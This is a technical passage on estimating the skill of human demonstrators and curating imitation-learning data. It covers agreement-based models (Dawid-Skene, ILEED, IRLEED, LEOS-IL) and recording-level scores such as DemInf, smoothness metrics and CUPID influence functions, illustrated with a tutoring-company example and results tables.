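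A language model can rate every session, which removes most of the noise that comes from watching only a few. Rating more sessions doesn't remove a bias that affects all the ratings, such as one toward long explanations. The company should therefore use past recordings to compare the ratings with pupils' results. If the ratings had a true correlation of 0.28 with tutors' effects, their expected correlation with one year of exam results would be 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.19. With 200 tutors, the standard error would be about 0.07. That is small enough to show that the ratings carry some information but not how much, because the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48. The company can also repeat Delgado and Sartain's test by checking whether the model gives the same tutor higher ratings when the pupils are stronger.

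## Inferring skill from agreement among demonstrators

If several people have handled the same cases, a company may be able to estimate their skill from how often they agree, without waiting for outcomes or needing experts to rate the work. The method began in medicine with *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often each person makes mistakes in recording facts about patients when nobody knows the true facts.

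### Three people and no answer key

Suppose three tutors judge whether each answer in the same long series of wrong answers was a slip or a misconception. They are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two tutors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first and second agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The first and third agree in 58%, and the second and third in 56%.

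Someone who knows only these three rates can work back to the accuracies. If p<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy of tutor i and A<sub>ij</sub> is how often tutors i and j agree, then

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = 0.64, so 2p<sub>1</sub> − 1 is 0.8 and the first tutor's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives 2p<sub>2</sub> − 1 = 0.6 and 2p<sub>3</sub> − 1 = 0.2, so the other two tutors' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6.

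But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. These fit the agreement rates equally well. No amount of agreement data can rule them out, because swapping right and wrong on every case leaves all the agreements unchanged. Choosing between the two solutions requires either assuming that most people do better than chance or checking a few of the answers.

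Dawid and Skene's full model gives each person a separate error rate for each true answer, since a doctor may miss few cancers but raise many false alarms. With two possible answers, three people can produce eight patterns of response, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each person and the share of cases in which a given answer is true. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that three people are enough to determine these unknowns, apart from the same swap, provided that their answers carry some information and their errors are independent.

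For larger groups, Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM). This algorithm can start by treating the majority's answers as true and measuring each person's error rates against them. Those rates give a better guess at the true answers, which gives better error rates, and the two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

When the tutors' accuracies are known, weighting their votes works better than taking a simple majority. In the example, the majority is right in 87.6% of cases, less often than the first tutor alone. The best weight for each vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the tutor's accuracy. This gives weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the first tutor should overrule the other two even when they agree. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the move from majority votes to models of this kind a milestone.

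The estimates need a lot of shared cases if some people are close to guessing. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the first tutor's estimated accuracy would be about 0.05. If the third tutor were right 80% of the time instead of 60%, the standard error would be about 0.02.

### Agreement among doctors and forecasters

A cruder method skips the algebra and ranks people by their average agreement with everyone else. In the example the averages are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.57, which is the right order. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out when this succeeds. For two people i and j in a group of N who make independent errors, the expected gap in average agreement is

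$$E(\bar S_j)-E(\bar S_i)=(p_j-p_i)\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot(2\bar p-1)$$

where p̄ is the average accuracy of everyone else. If p̄ is above 0.5, the more accurate person agrees with others more often. If it is only slightly above 0.5, the gap is small. With p̄ at 0.6, ten percentage points of accuracy become two points of agreement even in a large group. Below 0.5 the order reverses.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the prediction on four sets of human decisions for which the right answers later became known.

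| Decision | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to recall a woman after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Whether a skin lesion is a melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Whether a political or economic event will happen | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

People chosen because they agreed with others on one set of cases also did better than average on other cases, and 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify them. The errors in these data were moderately correlated, so the method can work even when errors are not fully independent.

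The tutoring company could try this in an afternoon by giving all 200 tutors the same 30 written situations, each with two possible replies. The tutors' agreement scores would need a correlation of 0.69 with their true effects to select tutors as well as one year of exam results does. The figures in the table are close to that, but they measure something easier, accuracy on the same kind of decision that was used to compare people. A tutor who picks the right reply on paper may still explain it badly to a child.

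### From answers to policies

Recorded work is harder to compare than answers to a questionnaire. Demonstrators meet different situations, they can choose among many actions, and several actions may be equally good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted the approach to such data with a method called ILEED. It treats each demonstrator as a noisy version of the best policy:

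$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|},\qquad \rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot w_i\big)$$

Here π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ<sub>i</sub>(s) is demonstrator i's expertise in situation s. The vector f(s) gives how much each of several skills matters in that situation, w<sub>i</sub> gives how good the demonstrator is at each one, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model can therefore represent a tutor who is an expert on fractions but a novice on geometry. Training adjusts the policy, f and w together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. If every expertise level is 1, the method reduces to behaviour cloning.

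Suppose there are four possible replies to a pupil's mistake, and the best policy always asks a question. A tutor with an expertise level of 0.8 asks one 85% of the time and gives each of the other replies 5% of the time. A tutor with a level of 0.2 asks one 40% of the time and gives each of the others 20% of the time. Cloning both tutors equally produces a policy that asks a question 62.5% of the time, whereas ILEED can attribute the other replies to noise and remove them.

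It may not remove all the ambiguity, though. The same recordings would arise if the best policy asked only 85% of the time and the two tutors had expertise levels of 1 and 0.25. Unlike the swap, this ambiguity can lead the method to mistake a somewhat noisy policy for the best one and overestimate everyone's expertise. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy can be recovered if the skills each situation requires are already known and different situations draw on overlapping skills, but in practice the method has to learn those skills from the recordings. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether a unique answer exists once models of human labelling include the difficulty of each item. The ambiguity does little harm in this example because both explanations rank the tutors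 in the same order and identify asking as the most likely reply.

Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED on simple grid games with ten simulated demonstrators, which were trained policies with random actions mixed in. When only one of the ten was competent, ILEED scored 0.91 in a game about avoiding obstacles, compared with 0.18 for plain cloning and 0.95 for the original policy. But cloning scored only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators acted well 99% of the time, so finding the good demonstrator can't be the whole reason for ILEED's advantage.

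The experiments with ILEED also used recordings of RoboMimic's six human operators doing the Square task. The table shows success rates for ILEED and for cloning with a recurrent network.

| Operators | Cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED's gain was largest within each pair of similar operators and absent when all six were mixed together. If the gain came from telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should have been largest in the full mix. ILEED may instead be removing noise from everyone's actions, or it may help less as the amount of data grows. Each figure averages only three training runs, so some of the pattern could be chance.

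Chess gives better evidence that the method can rank people. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames from an online chess site, divided the players into fifths by rating, and had ILEED estimate each fifth's expertise without the ratings or game results. The estimates were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933, from the weakest fifth to the strongest. The order is right, although the top two are nearly equal. The policy ILEED learned still played very poorly, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move, compared with 4.0 for plain cloning.

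Letting skill depend on the situation made no difference in the grid games or with the robot operators, so Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single expertise level in those experiments. It did help in a test with three simulated demonstrators, who were each expert at one of three tasks and almost always acted at random in the other two. ILEED averaged 0.70 across the tasks when skill could vary by situation and 0.19 when it could not, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. A company whose tutors specialise would therefore want the version that lets skill vary.

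### Mistakes that lean one way

ILEED assumes that an unskilled person picks actions at random, which few people do. A weak tutor is more likely to talk too much in every session than to pick replies at random.

An earlier method, *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), makes the milder assumption that a demonstrator aims at the best action but misses by a random amount. It uses the typical size of the miss as the measure of expertise. It learns these sizes together with a reward function, then trains a policy by reinforcement learning. In a test with ten simulated demonstrators, it ranked them correctly and estimated their noise well, except for the least skilled. Because it assumes that misses are centred on the best action, it cannot represent a tutor who always sets work that is too easy.

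Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, added such consistent errors. Their method, IRLEED, supposes that demonstrator i acts according to

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{r+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

where r is the true reward, ε<sub>i</sub> is the demonstrator's personal bias about what is worth doing, Q is the long-run value of an action under the biased reward, and β<sub>i</sub> is how reliably the demonstrator picks actions with a high value. A tutor who cares too much about finishing the syllabus has a large ε even if every decision serves that aim perfectly.

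The extra term helped most when demonstrators were both biased and erratic. In a simulated lunar landing task with such demonstrators, IRLEED's policy reached 134% of the best demonstrator's score and ILEED's reached 84%, both without any practice. In the video game Q*bert, adding human recordings to those of a trained policy raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336 but lowered ILEED's from 5,926 to 5,511. The human recordings also differed from the test game in colour and frame rate, so the Q*bert results partly reflect how well each method tolerates mismatched data.

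### Guessing who acted

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced LEOS-IL, a method that makes almost no assumption about what bad actions look like. It models every demonstrator as mixing the same two policies, one good and one bad, in different proportions. Demonstrator i's expertise level, α<sub>i</sub>, is the share of that person's actions that come from the good policy.

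The method trains a network to predict who performed each recorded action. If good tutors ask questions more often than weak ones, then seeing a question should make a good tutor the likelier author. The network can therefore learn which actions are good by learning whose they are. It gives each action an optimality score, x, which is the chance that the action came from the good policy if good and bad actions were equally common. A fixed formula converts this score into a prediction of who acted. With the setting Pan and colleagues use, the formula simplifies to

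$$P(\text{demonstrator } i\mid s,a)\;\propto\;\mu_i\,\big[\alpha_i x+(1-\alpha_i)(1-x)\big]$$

where μ<sub>i</sub> is demonstrator i's share of the recordings. Suppose tutor A acts well 90% of the time, tutor B acts well 10% of the time, and each supplied half the data. The chance that A performed an action is then 0.1 + 0.8x. If the recordings show that A performs a certain kind of action 74% of the time, its score is 0.8.

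The expertise levels are unknown at the start, so the method begins with random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It trains the scores using those levels, then resets each person's level to the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeats both steps. If all the levels end up nearly equal, it starts again from new random values.

As in the three-tutor example, replacing every α with 1 − α and every x with 1 − x leaves the formula unchanged, so the method may label the bad policy good. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about five recorded actions and reversing all the scores if most of the labels are wrong. Asking about a single action worked about as well.

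In a second stage, a new policy practises the task and earns a reward for actions with high scores. The scoring network keeps training, with the policy's attempts as bad examples and the recorded actions that currently score highest as good ones. This helps it score actions in situations the demonstrators never met.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated bodies that learn to run or swim, with six demonstrators per task. When the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, about 99.9% of the actions LEOS-IL labelled good were good. Its policies scored at least twice as high as those from any competing method without labels, and about as high as policies trained only on the good actions.

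The harder test used levels from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth of all actions were good. The table shows precision (the share of actions labelled good that really were good) before and after the second stage, and the final policies' scores.

| Task | Precision before | Precision after | LEOS-IL | Best method without labels | Trained on good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 51.8% | 98.2% | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
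| HalfCheetah | 73.7% | 99.9% | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 78.8% | 87.9% | 195 | 49 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 43.0% | 92.4% | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

The formula shows why precision fell. With levels of 0.9 and 0.1, tutor A took 10% of the actions with a score of zero and 50% of those with a score of 0.5. With levels of 0.15 and 0.05, the two figures are 47% and 50%, so an error of three percentage points in the estimated probability that A acted is enough to push a bad action over the threshold. The 90.3% accuracy on Ant before the second stage obscures this problem, because labelling every action bad would have given 90%.

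Even in this test, LEOS-IL ranked the six demonstrators correctly on every task. On Ant, it estimated their levels at 0.15 to 0.25 instead of the correct 0.05 to 0.15. A company that only wants to know whom to copy could accept that error because the ranking is still correct.

The second stage requires an estimate of what share of the recordings are good. Pan and colleagues used the true share, which a company wouldn't know. On Ant in the hard test, the policy scored 5,932 with the correct figure of 10%, but 3,664 with 15% and 1,757 with 20%. Guessing too low did much less harm, as the policy still scored 5,888 with 5%.

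A more serious limitation is that none of the demonstrators were people. Pan and colleagues made them by mixing actions from two policies, one fully trained and one from early in the same training. All six therefore erred in the same way, as the method assumes. This also makes the comparison with ILEED a little unfair, because ILEED assumes random errors and gets no practice. ILEED did about as well as plain cloning in these tests.

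Real tutors differ in ways unrelated to quality. If half of them teach by worked examples and half by questions, the network can most easily guess who acted from the method, and it may treat one method as good and the other as bad. Similarly, if senior tutors get the strongest pupils, a pupil's correct answer suggests that the tutor is senior, so sessions with strong pupils may get high scores whatever the tutor does. The company could reduce this second problem by training the network only on sessions with randomly assigned pupils.

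### When people share a mistake

Methods based on agreement work because good demonstrations tend to be alike, while mistakes vary from person to person. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls Dawid and Skene's assumption of independent errors "a simplified version of reality", though a very useful one. When errors are far from independent, the resulting skill estimates can be worse than having none.

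Suppose the first of three tutors is right in 90% of cases and the other two in 60%. The two weaker tutors took the same training course, so they agree with each other in 80% of cases instead of the 52% that independent errors would give. Each agrees with the first tutor in 58% of cases. The formula from the start of the section then puts the first tutor's accuracy at 60% and that of the other two at 89%. More cases would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

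The same thing happens in the larger group of the fractions example. If 120 of the 200 tutors always give the answer away and 80 always ask how the pupil got there, each of the 120 agrees with about 60% of their colleagues and each of the 80 with about 40%. Ranking by agreement would put everyone who gives the answer away above everyone who asks. A lone tutor who had found a better method than either would agree with nobody and be ranked the least skilled.

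The human data from Kurvers and colleagues contain a mild version of this. Agreement predicted accuracy only on cases where the majority was right. Most cases were of that kind, so the people selected for agreement were better overall, but they were no better on the cases that most of their colleagues got wrong. For those cases, Kurvers and colleagues point to a method by Prelec and others that favours answers that are more popular than people expect. If 40% of tutors would ask a question but tutors on average predict that only 20% would, this counts in favour of asking.

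More elaborate models don't avoid the problem. In IRLEED, a bias that every demonstrator shares can move from the personal terms into the "true" reward without changing any prediction, and the method's penalty on large personal biases encourages this shift. LEOS-IL gives a neutral score of about 0.5 to a habit that good and bad tutors share equally, because the habit doesn't help identify who acted. The expert's answers can reverse the whole scale, but they can't correct the score of one bad habit when the rest of the scale is right.

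A company can make shared mistakes less likely by comparing tutors who learned to teach in different places. If two tutors took the same course, they may agree only because of what it taught them, and that explanation is less likely if they trained in different countries. A mistake that the whole profession makes would still look like skill. To solve for accuracies as in the first example, the company would need at least three groups whose mistakes are unrelated.

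## Scoring single demonstrations from the recording or from the trained policy

Most of the methods so far score people. A company may also want to score single sessions without raters or exam results, since even good tutors sometimes teach badly. Robotics researchers have two ways to do this for recordings of robot arms. One calculates a score from the recording alone, for example from how smoothly the arm moved. The other trains a policy on all the recordings, lets it attempt the task, and estimates how much each recording helped or hurt its performance.

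### Varied but predictable actions

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced DemInf, which scores a demonstration by how closely its actions depend on the situation. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

Here S is the situation, A is the action, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard something is to predict. H(A) measures how varied the actions are across the whole dataset, and H(A|S) measures how unpredictable an action remains once we know the situation.

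Suppose a pupil answers correctly half the time. A tutor who moves on after every right answer and asks a question after every wrong one has an H(A) of 1 bit and an H(A|S) of zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A tutor who tosses a coin to choose between the same two actions scores zero, because the pupil's answer doesn't help predict the action. A tutor who always moves on also scores zero, because the action never varies and H(A) is therefore zero.

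A policy can copy predictable behaviour more accurately. Predictability also limits the harm from hidden information. If some tutors act on a pupil's file that isn't in the recording, their actions look random to the learner, which raises the unpredictability, H(A|S). The variety term stops a curator from achieving perfect predictability by keeping only demonstrations of the same action in every situation.

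To estimate the score from a few hundred recordings, DemInf first uses neural networks to compress each situation and each action into a short list of numbers. For every recorded moment, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar moment, counting situation and action together. It then counts how many other moments have a situation within that distance (n<sub>s</sub>) and how many have an action within it (n<sub>a</sub>). Leaving out constants, the moment's score is

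$$\hat I = -\psi(n_s+1) - \psi(n_a+1)$$

where ψ is a function close to the logarithm. The score is high when few other moments match on the situation alone or on the action alone, which means that the two go together in a distinctive way. A demonstration's score is the average over its moments. Hejna and colleagues don't discard single low-scoring moments, because the exact instant at which a gripper should close is hard to predict but essential to the task.

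The tests of DemInf used recordings that experts had already labelled for quality, including those of RoboMimic's six operators. On most tasks, its ranking matched the labels at least as well as the alternatives did. For policies that learned from camera images, filtering with DemInf improved success on Can by over 10% compared with using all the recordings, and only DemInf improved on the full set for Square. When a real arm had to put a pen in a cup, training on the half of the recordings that DemInf selected produced a much better policy than training on a random half, but training on all of them worked slightly better still.

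Long pauses raise a demonstration's DemInf score because a robot that stands still is easy to predict. The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeded, and it can favour a common mistake. In effect, each moment's score estimates the logarithm of p(a|s)/p(a), which compares how common the action is in that situation with how common it is overall. In the fractions example, 60% of tutors give the answer away and 40% ask a question. If the two actions are equally common across all the recordings, giving the answer scores +0.26 bits and asking scores −0.32. Selecting demonstrations with DemInf would therefore favour the majority's habit, much as ranking tutors by agreement would.

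### Smooth movement as a sign of skill

Research on human movement suggests another score. Skilled people reach for things in a few smooth strokes, while beginners make many small corrections. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, turned this into a method called RINSE. They explain why jerky recordings might harm a policy by splitting its expected squared error into two parts:

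$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s)-a\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s)-\mu(s)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)]$$

where π(s) is the policy's action and μ(s) is the average recorded action in that situation. Training can reduce only the first part. The second is disagreement among the recordings themselves, and removing erratic ones may lower it, at the cost of having less data.

RINSE offers two scores. Spectral Arc Length (SAL) uses only the arm's speed. It splits the speed over time into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve:

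$$\mathrm{SAL} = -\sum_k \sqrt{(f_k-f_{k-1})^2+(L_k-L_{k-1})^2}$$

where L<sub>k</sub> is the logarithm of the strength of frequency f<sub>k</sub>. Hesitations and corrections add high frequencies, which lengthen the curve and lower the score. Trajectory-Envelope Distance (TED) cuts the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and measures how far the arm strayed from it. The cuts prevent a necessary grasp from counting as a jerk.

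Kulkarni and colleagues then trained diffusion policies on the smoothest recordings.

| Task | Recordings kept | Chosen by TED | Chosen by SAL | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, two simulated arms | 50 of 300 | 46% | 55% | 39% |
| Square, simulated | 50 of 300 | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Tool Hang, simulated | 100 of 200 | 58% | 71% | 63% |
| Pushing a block, real arm | 100 of 200 | 88% | 84% | 68% |
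| Pick and place, real arm | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% |

Smoothness is clearly somewhat informative, since a sixth of the Square recordings did about as well as all of them. It is less certain that filtering beats using every recording, because each figure for the real arm comes from 25 trials, and even the gap between 88% and 68% could be partly luck. Random sets of 100 recordings averaged 59% on the same task, and TED also beat random selection at two other set sizes.

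Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, proposed an even simpler score, the total power of the arm's path across all frequencies:

$$W = \sum_\Omega \sum_{d=1}^{3} |X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

where X<sub>d</sub>(Ω) is the strength of frequency Ω in the arm's position along dimension d. A lower W is meant to indicate a smoother recording. Ranking 300 recordings took 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf.

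In a test of the power score, five residents of a retirement community, most of them about 80 years old, taught a robot to open a microwave. Each resident's 15 to 20 recordings were used to adapt π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. The average success rate was 15% with all the recordings, 27% with the 60% that DemInf ranked highest, and 38% with the 60% that had the lowest power. For one resident, however, DemInf did much better than the power score.

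### Smooth or just short?

Taken literally, the formula for W doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power across all frequencies equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. Visiting the same positions in a jerkier order would therefore leave W unchanged, while making the same movement at half speed would roughly quadruple it. The score may work well mainly because clumsy operators take longer.

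In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) found this problem in SAL, one of RINSE's scores. On RoboMimic's Can task, the better operators took about 7 seconds on average and the worse ones about 15. Given one recording from each group, SAL identified the better operator's 95% of the time, but picking the shorter recording worked 96% of the time. When Bassi compared only recordings of similar length, SAL's accuracy fell to 63%, while mean jerk, the cruder measure SAL was supposed to improve on, reached 90%. That comparison included only seven of the worse operators' recordings, but the same pattern appeared on the Square task.

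Recording length can be a useful clue to a demonstration's quality when the task is moving a can, but it would be dangerous to rely on in tutoring, where asking how a pupil reached an answer takes longer than giving the right answer.

Bassi also tested whether smoothness can separate successes from failures, using 3,900 machine-generated attempts at Can, all 150 steps long, of which 18% succeeded. TED tended to favour the failures. In the examples Bassi examined, a failed arm hovered in place while its gripper opened and closed, and a smooth curve can follow that motion closely. A successful grasp needed a large, committed movement. Plain cloning on the half TED ranked best succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random half and 89% for the successful attempts alone.

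This test goes beyond what RINSE was designed for, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume someone has already removed the failures. Bassi also used a reimplementation of TED instead of the original code. Still, the result is a good reason to apply smoothness scores only after checking for success. The effect of filtering also depends on the type of policy, since filtering by jerk made no detectable difference to plain cloning but raised a diffusion policy's success from 12% to 21%.

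### What one demonstration does to the policy

Such scores assume that certain features of a recording make it good to learn from. A direct test would train the policy with and without each demonstration and compare the results, but 5,000 sessions would require 5,000 extra training runs. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each demonstration's effect from a single trained policy by using influence functions, which predict how a small change in the data would change a fitted model.

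Let L(θ) be the average cloning loss. Training finds parameters θ at which its gradient, ∇L, is zero. Now give demonstration ξ a small extra weight ε. The parameters shift by some amount δ to a new minimum, where

$$G\delta + \varepsilon\nabla\ell_\xi \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \approx -\varepsilon\,G^{-1}\nabla\ell_\xi$$

Here ℓ<sub>ξ</sub> is the loss on that demonstration and G is the matrix of second derivatives of L. If J is the policy's expected return when it performs the task, the change in J per unit of extra weight is

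$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla J^{\top} G^{-1}\nabla \ell_\xi$$

A demonstration with a positive score improves the policy. With n demonstrations, removing this one would change J by about −Ψ(ξ)/n.

J can't be differentiated directly, because it depends on how the world responds to the policy. Reinforcement learning has a standard way around this, which estimates ∇J from rollouts by weighting the gradient of each action's log-probability by how the rollout ended. Substituting that estimate gives

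$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\varphi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where R(τ) is +1 if rollout τ succeeded and −1 if it failed, T is the length of an episode, and φ is how much extra weight on the recorded action a would raise the log-probability of the action a′ that the policy took. In other words, a demonstration gains credit for encouraging the actions in successful rollouts and loses credit for encouraging those in failed ones.

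Suppose 100 recordings show a pupil getting a fraction wrong. In 60 the tutor gives the answer, which helps 50% of pupils, and in 40 the tutor asks a question, which helps 80%. The cloned policy asks a question 40% of the time and helps 62% of pupils. According to the influence formula, removing one recording that gives the answer would raise the share helped by 0.12 percentage points, and removing one that asks a question would lower it by 0.18. Retraining on the other 99 recordings gives the same numbers. Recordings that give the answer therefore get negative influence scores, even though they are the majority and scored higher under DemInf.

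The score also doesn't reward a demonstrator's luck, because it uses the policy's results instead of the demonstrator's. In the earlier gambling example, all 100 gambles would get the same negative score, including the ten that happened to pay. Similarly, tutors who succeeded because they had seen the pupil's file would get low scores if a policy copied them without the file and failed.

### The box and the bookshelf

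An earlier method, Demo-SCORE, also uses rollouts but asks a different question. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it at several points during training. They then train a small classifier to predict, from a single situation, whether it came from a successful or a failed rollout. A demonstration's score is the average prediction over its situations:

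$$\bar q(\xi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(\text{success}\mid s_t)$$

The method discards demonstrations that score below a threshold. This can remove strategies that work for people but not for the robot, such as picking up a spoon by its slippery edge. In simulated and real tasks, the method raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points, and fewer than 100 rollouts could be enough.

Demo-SCORE selects demonstrations that resemble successful rollouts, while CUPID estimates which demonstrations caused the successes. Agia and colleagues designed two tasks on a real robot arm where this difference matters.

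In the first, the arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. In 80 recordings it slid the box into place, and in 40 it picked the box up and moved it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on a random sample of the recordings always slid the box and always failed. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used, because its classifier needs some successes to learn from. Policies trained on recordings chosen by CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. DemInf did badly because the sliding recordings were more uniform, so it rated them higher.

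In theory, CUPID's exact formula shouldn't help here either. If every rollout fails, a tiny change to the policy doesn't affect its results, so every demonstration has an expected score of zero. For diffusion policies, however, Agia and colleagues replace an action's log-probability with a quantity that is easier to compute. With this substitute, the expected scores no longer have to be zero, which is probably why the sliding recordings still scored low.

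In the second task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull worked, but if another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically. Of the 80 recordings with a white background, 60 showed the horizontal pull. Another 40 recordings had a dark background and showed only the vertical pull. Against a white background, a policy trained on a random sample of the recordings often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials.

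CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls against a white background, and removing them raised success to 84%. With 25 trials per policy, a 40-point gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Demo-SCORE seemed to give low scores to demonstrations with a stacked book, because failed rollouts had the stack in common. A curator who followed those scores would discard the recordings that show how to handle a stack.

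CUPID's ranking stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on the simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task. Computing the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy, but the results can carry over to other policies. Recordings chosen with a small policy also improved π0, a much larger pretrained policy, on the box task and a knot-tying task.

Later work tries to make such scores more stable or easier to obtain. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that adding up influence over every step of every rollout gives unstable scores, and uses the largest single influence instead. *ATHENA* (2026) computes the scores for π0 itself, and *TUCO* (2026) uses influence functions to choose simulated demonstrations for training real robots. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither rollouts nor training on the candidate demonstrations.

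### When higher-rated demonstrations train worse policies

Agia and colleagues also compared the methods on RoboMimic, where each recording has a quality label based on its operator. When they removed recordings, DemInf kept the ones with the highest labels, but policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. On two of the three tasks, using the labels themselves to remove the lowest-rated recordings raised the average quality of the data but made the policy less successful.

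This is partly because a policy needs many varied recordings as well as skilled ones. On Square, removing almost any recordings made the policy worse, while on an easy lifting task about 15% of the recordings were enough. Weaker operators may also show how to recover from mistakes that better operators never make. Careful selection did help on the two-armed Transport task, which requires precision. There, training on fewer than a third of the recordings, chosen by a mixture of CUPID's score and a quality score, produced a better policy than the standard diffusion policy trained on all of them.

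In a separate comparison, Sojib and colleagues used RoboMimic and a set of recordings by 15 novices. Each method kept half of the recordings. The table shows success rates for policies that received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images.

| Recordings | All | Best half by human label | DemInf | CUPID | Lowest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, RoboMimic | 91% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
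| Square, RoboMimic | 87% | 85% | 89% | 77% | 90% |
| Can, novices | 31% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 86% |
| Square, novices | 44% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 79% |

Human labels were a useful guide to the novices' recordings, but the power score was better, even though it came closest to the labels by the average rating of the demonstrations selected with it. The differences were smaller with camera images.

CUPID's poor results here are hard to reconcile with those in the paper that introduced it. Novices' recordings are long and full of trial and error, so each score adds up many more noisy terms. Influence estimates also assume small changes to the data, and this test removed half of it. Neither explanation accounts for the result on RoboMimic's Square task, where other methods removed just as many recordings without harm. The evidence for CUPID's advantage is strongest in cases like the box and the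 bookshelf, where a particular way of doing the task fails for an identifiable reason.

### A wrong action at the key moment

To test seven scores that use only the recording, *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, June 2026) damaged good demonstrations in known ways. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. In one version, 40% of the demonstrations had subtle faults such as shaky movements, a tremor or an early end. In the other, 40% contained a single serious error, in which the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object. Every policy was trained on 150 demonstrations so that the amount of data couldn't affect the comparison.

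| Training set | Success with subtle faults | Success with dropped objects |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 55% | 36% |
| Filtered by smoothness | 70% | 27% |
| Filtered by unusual actions | 71% | 35% |
| Filtered by nearest neighbours | not reported | 48% |
| Perfect filtering | 72% | 63% |

Smoothness filtering removed most of the harm from shaky recordings but none of the harm from dropped objects. An arm can move smoothly even when it opens its gripper at the wrong time, and smoothness ranked the faulty demonstrations above the good ones about three quarters of the time. The nearest-neighbour score did best because it also uses the paths of the arm and the object, which helps identify episodes that took an unusual course. Even so, it recovered less than half of what perfect filtering would have.

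The audit used one simple simulator, one task and three training runs per method. Smoothness failed to help, but the drop from 36% to 27% is within the variation between runs, so the data don't show that it did damage. Bedi also chose the faults so that one kind would show in the arm's movements and the other only in how the episode unfolded, so scores based on movement alone were likely to miss the second.

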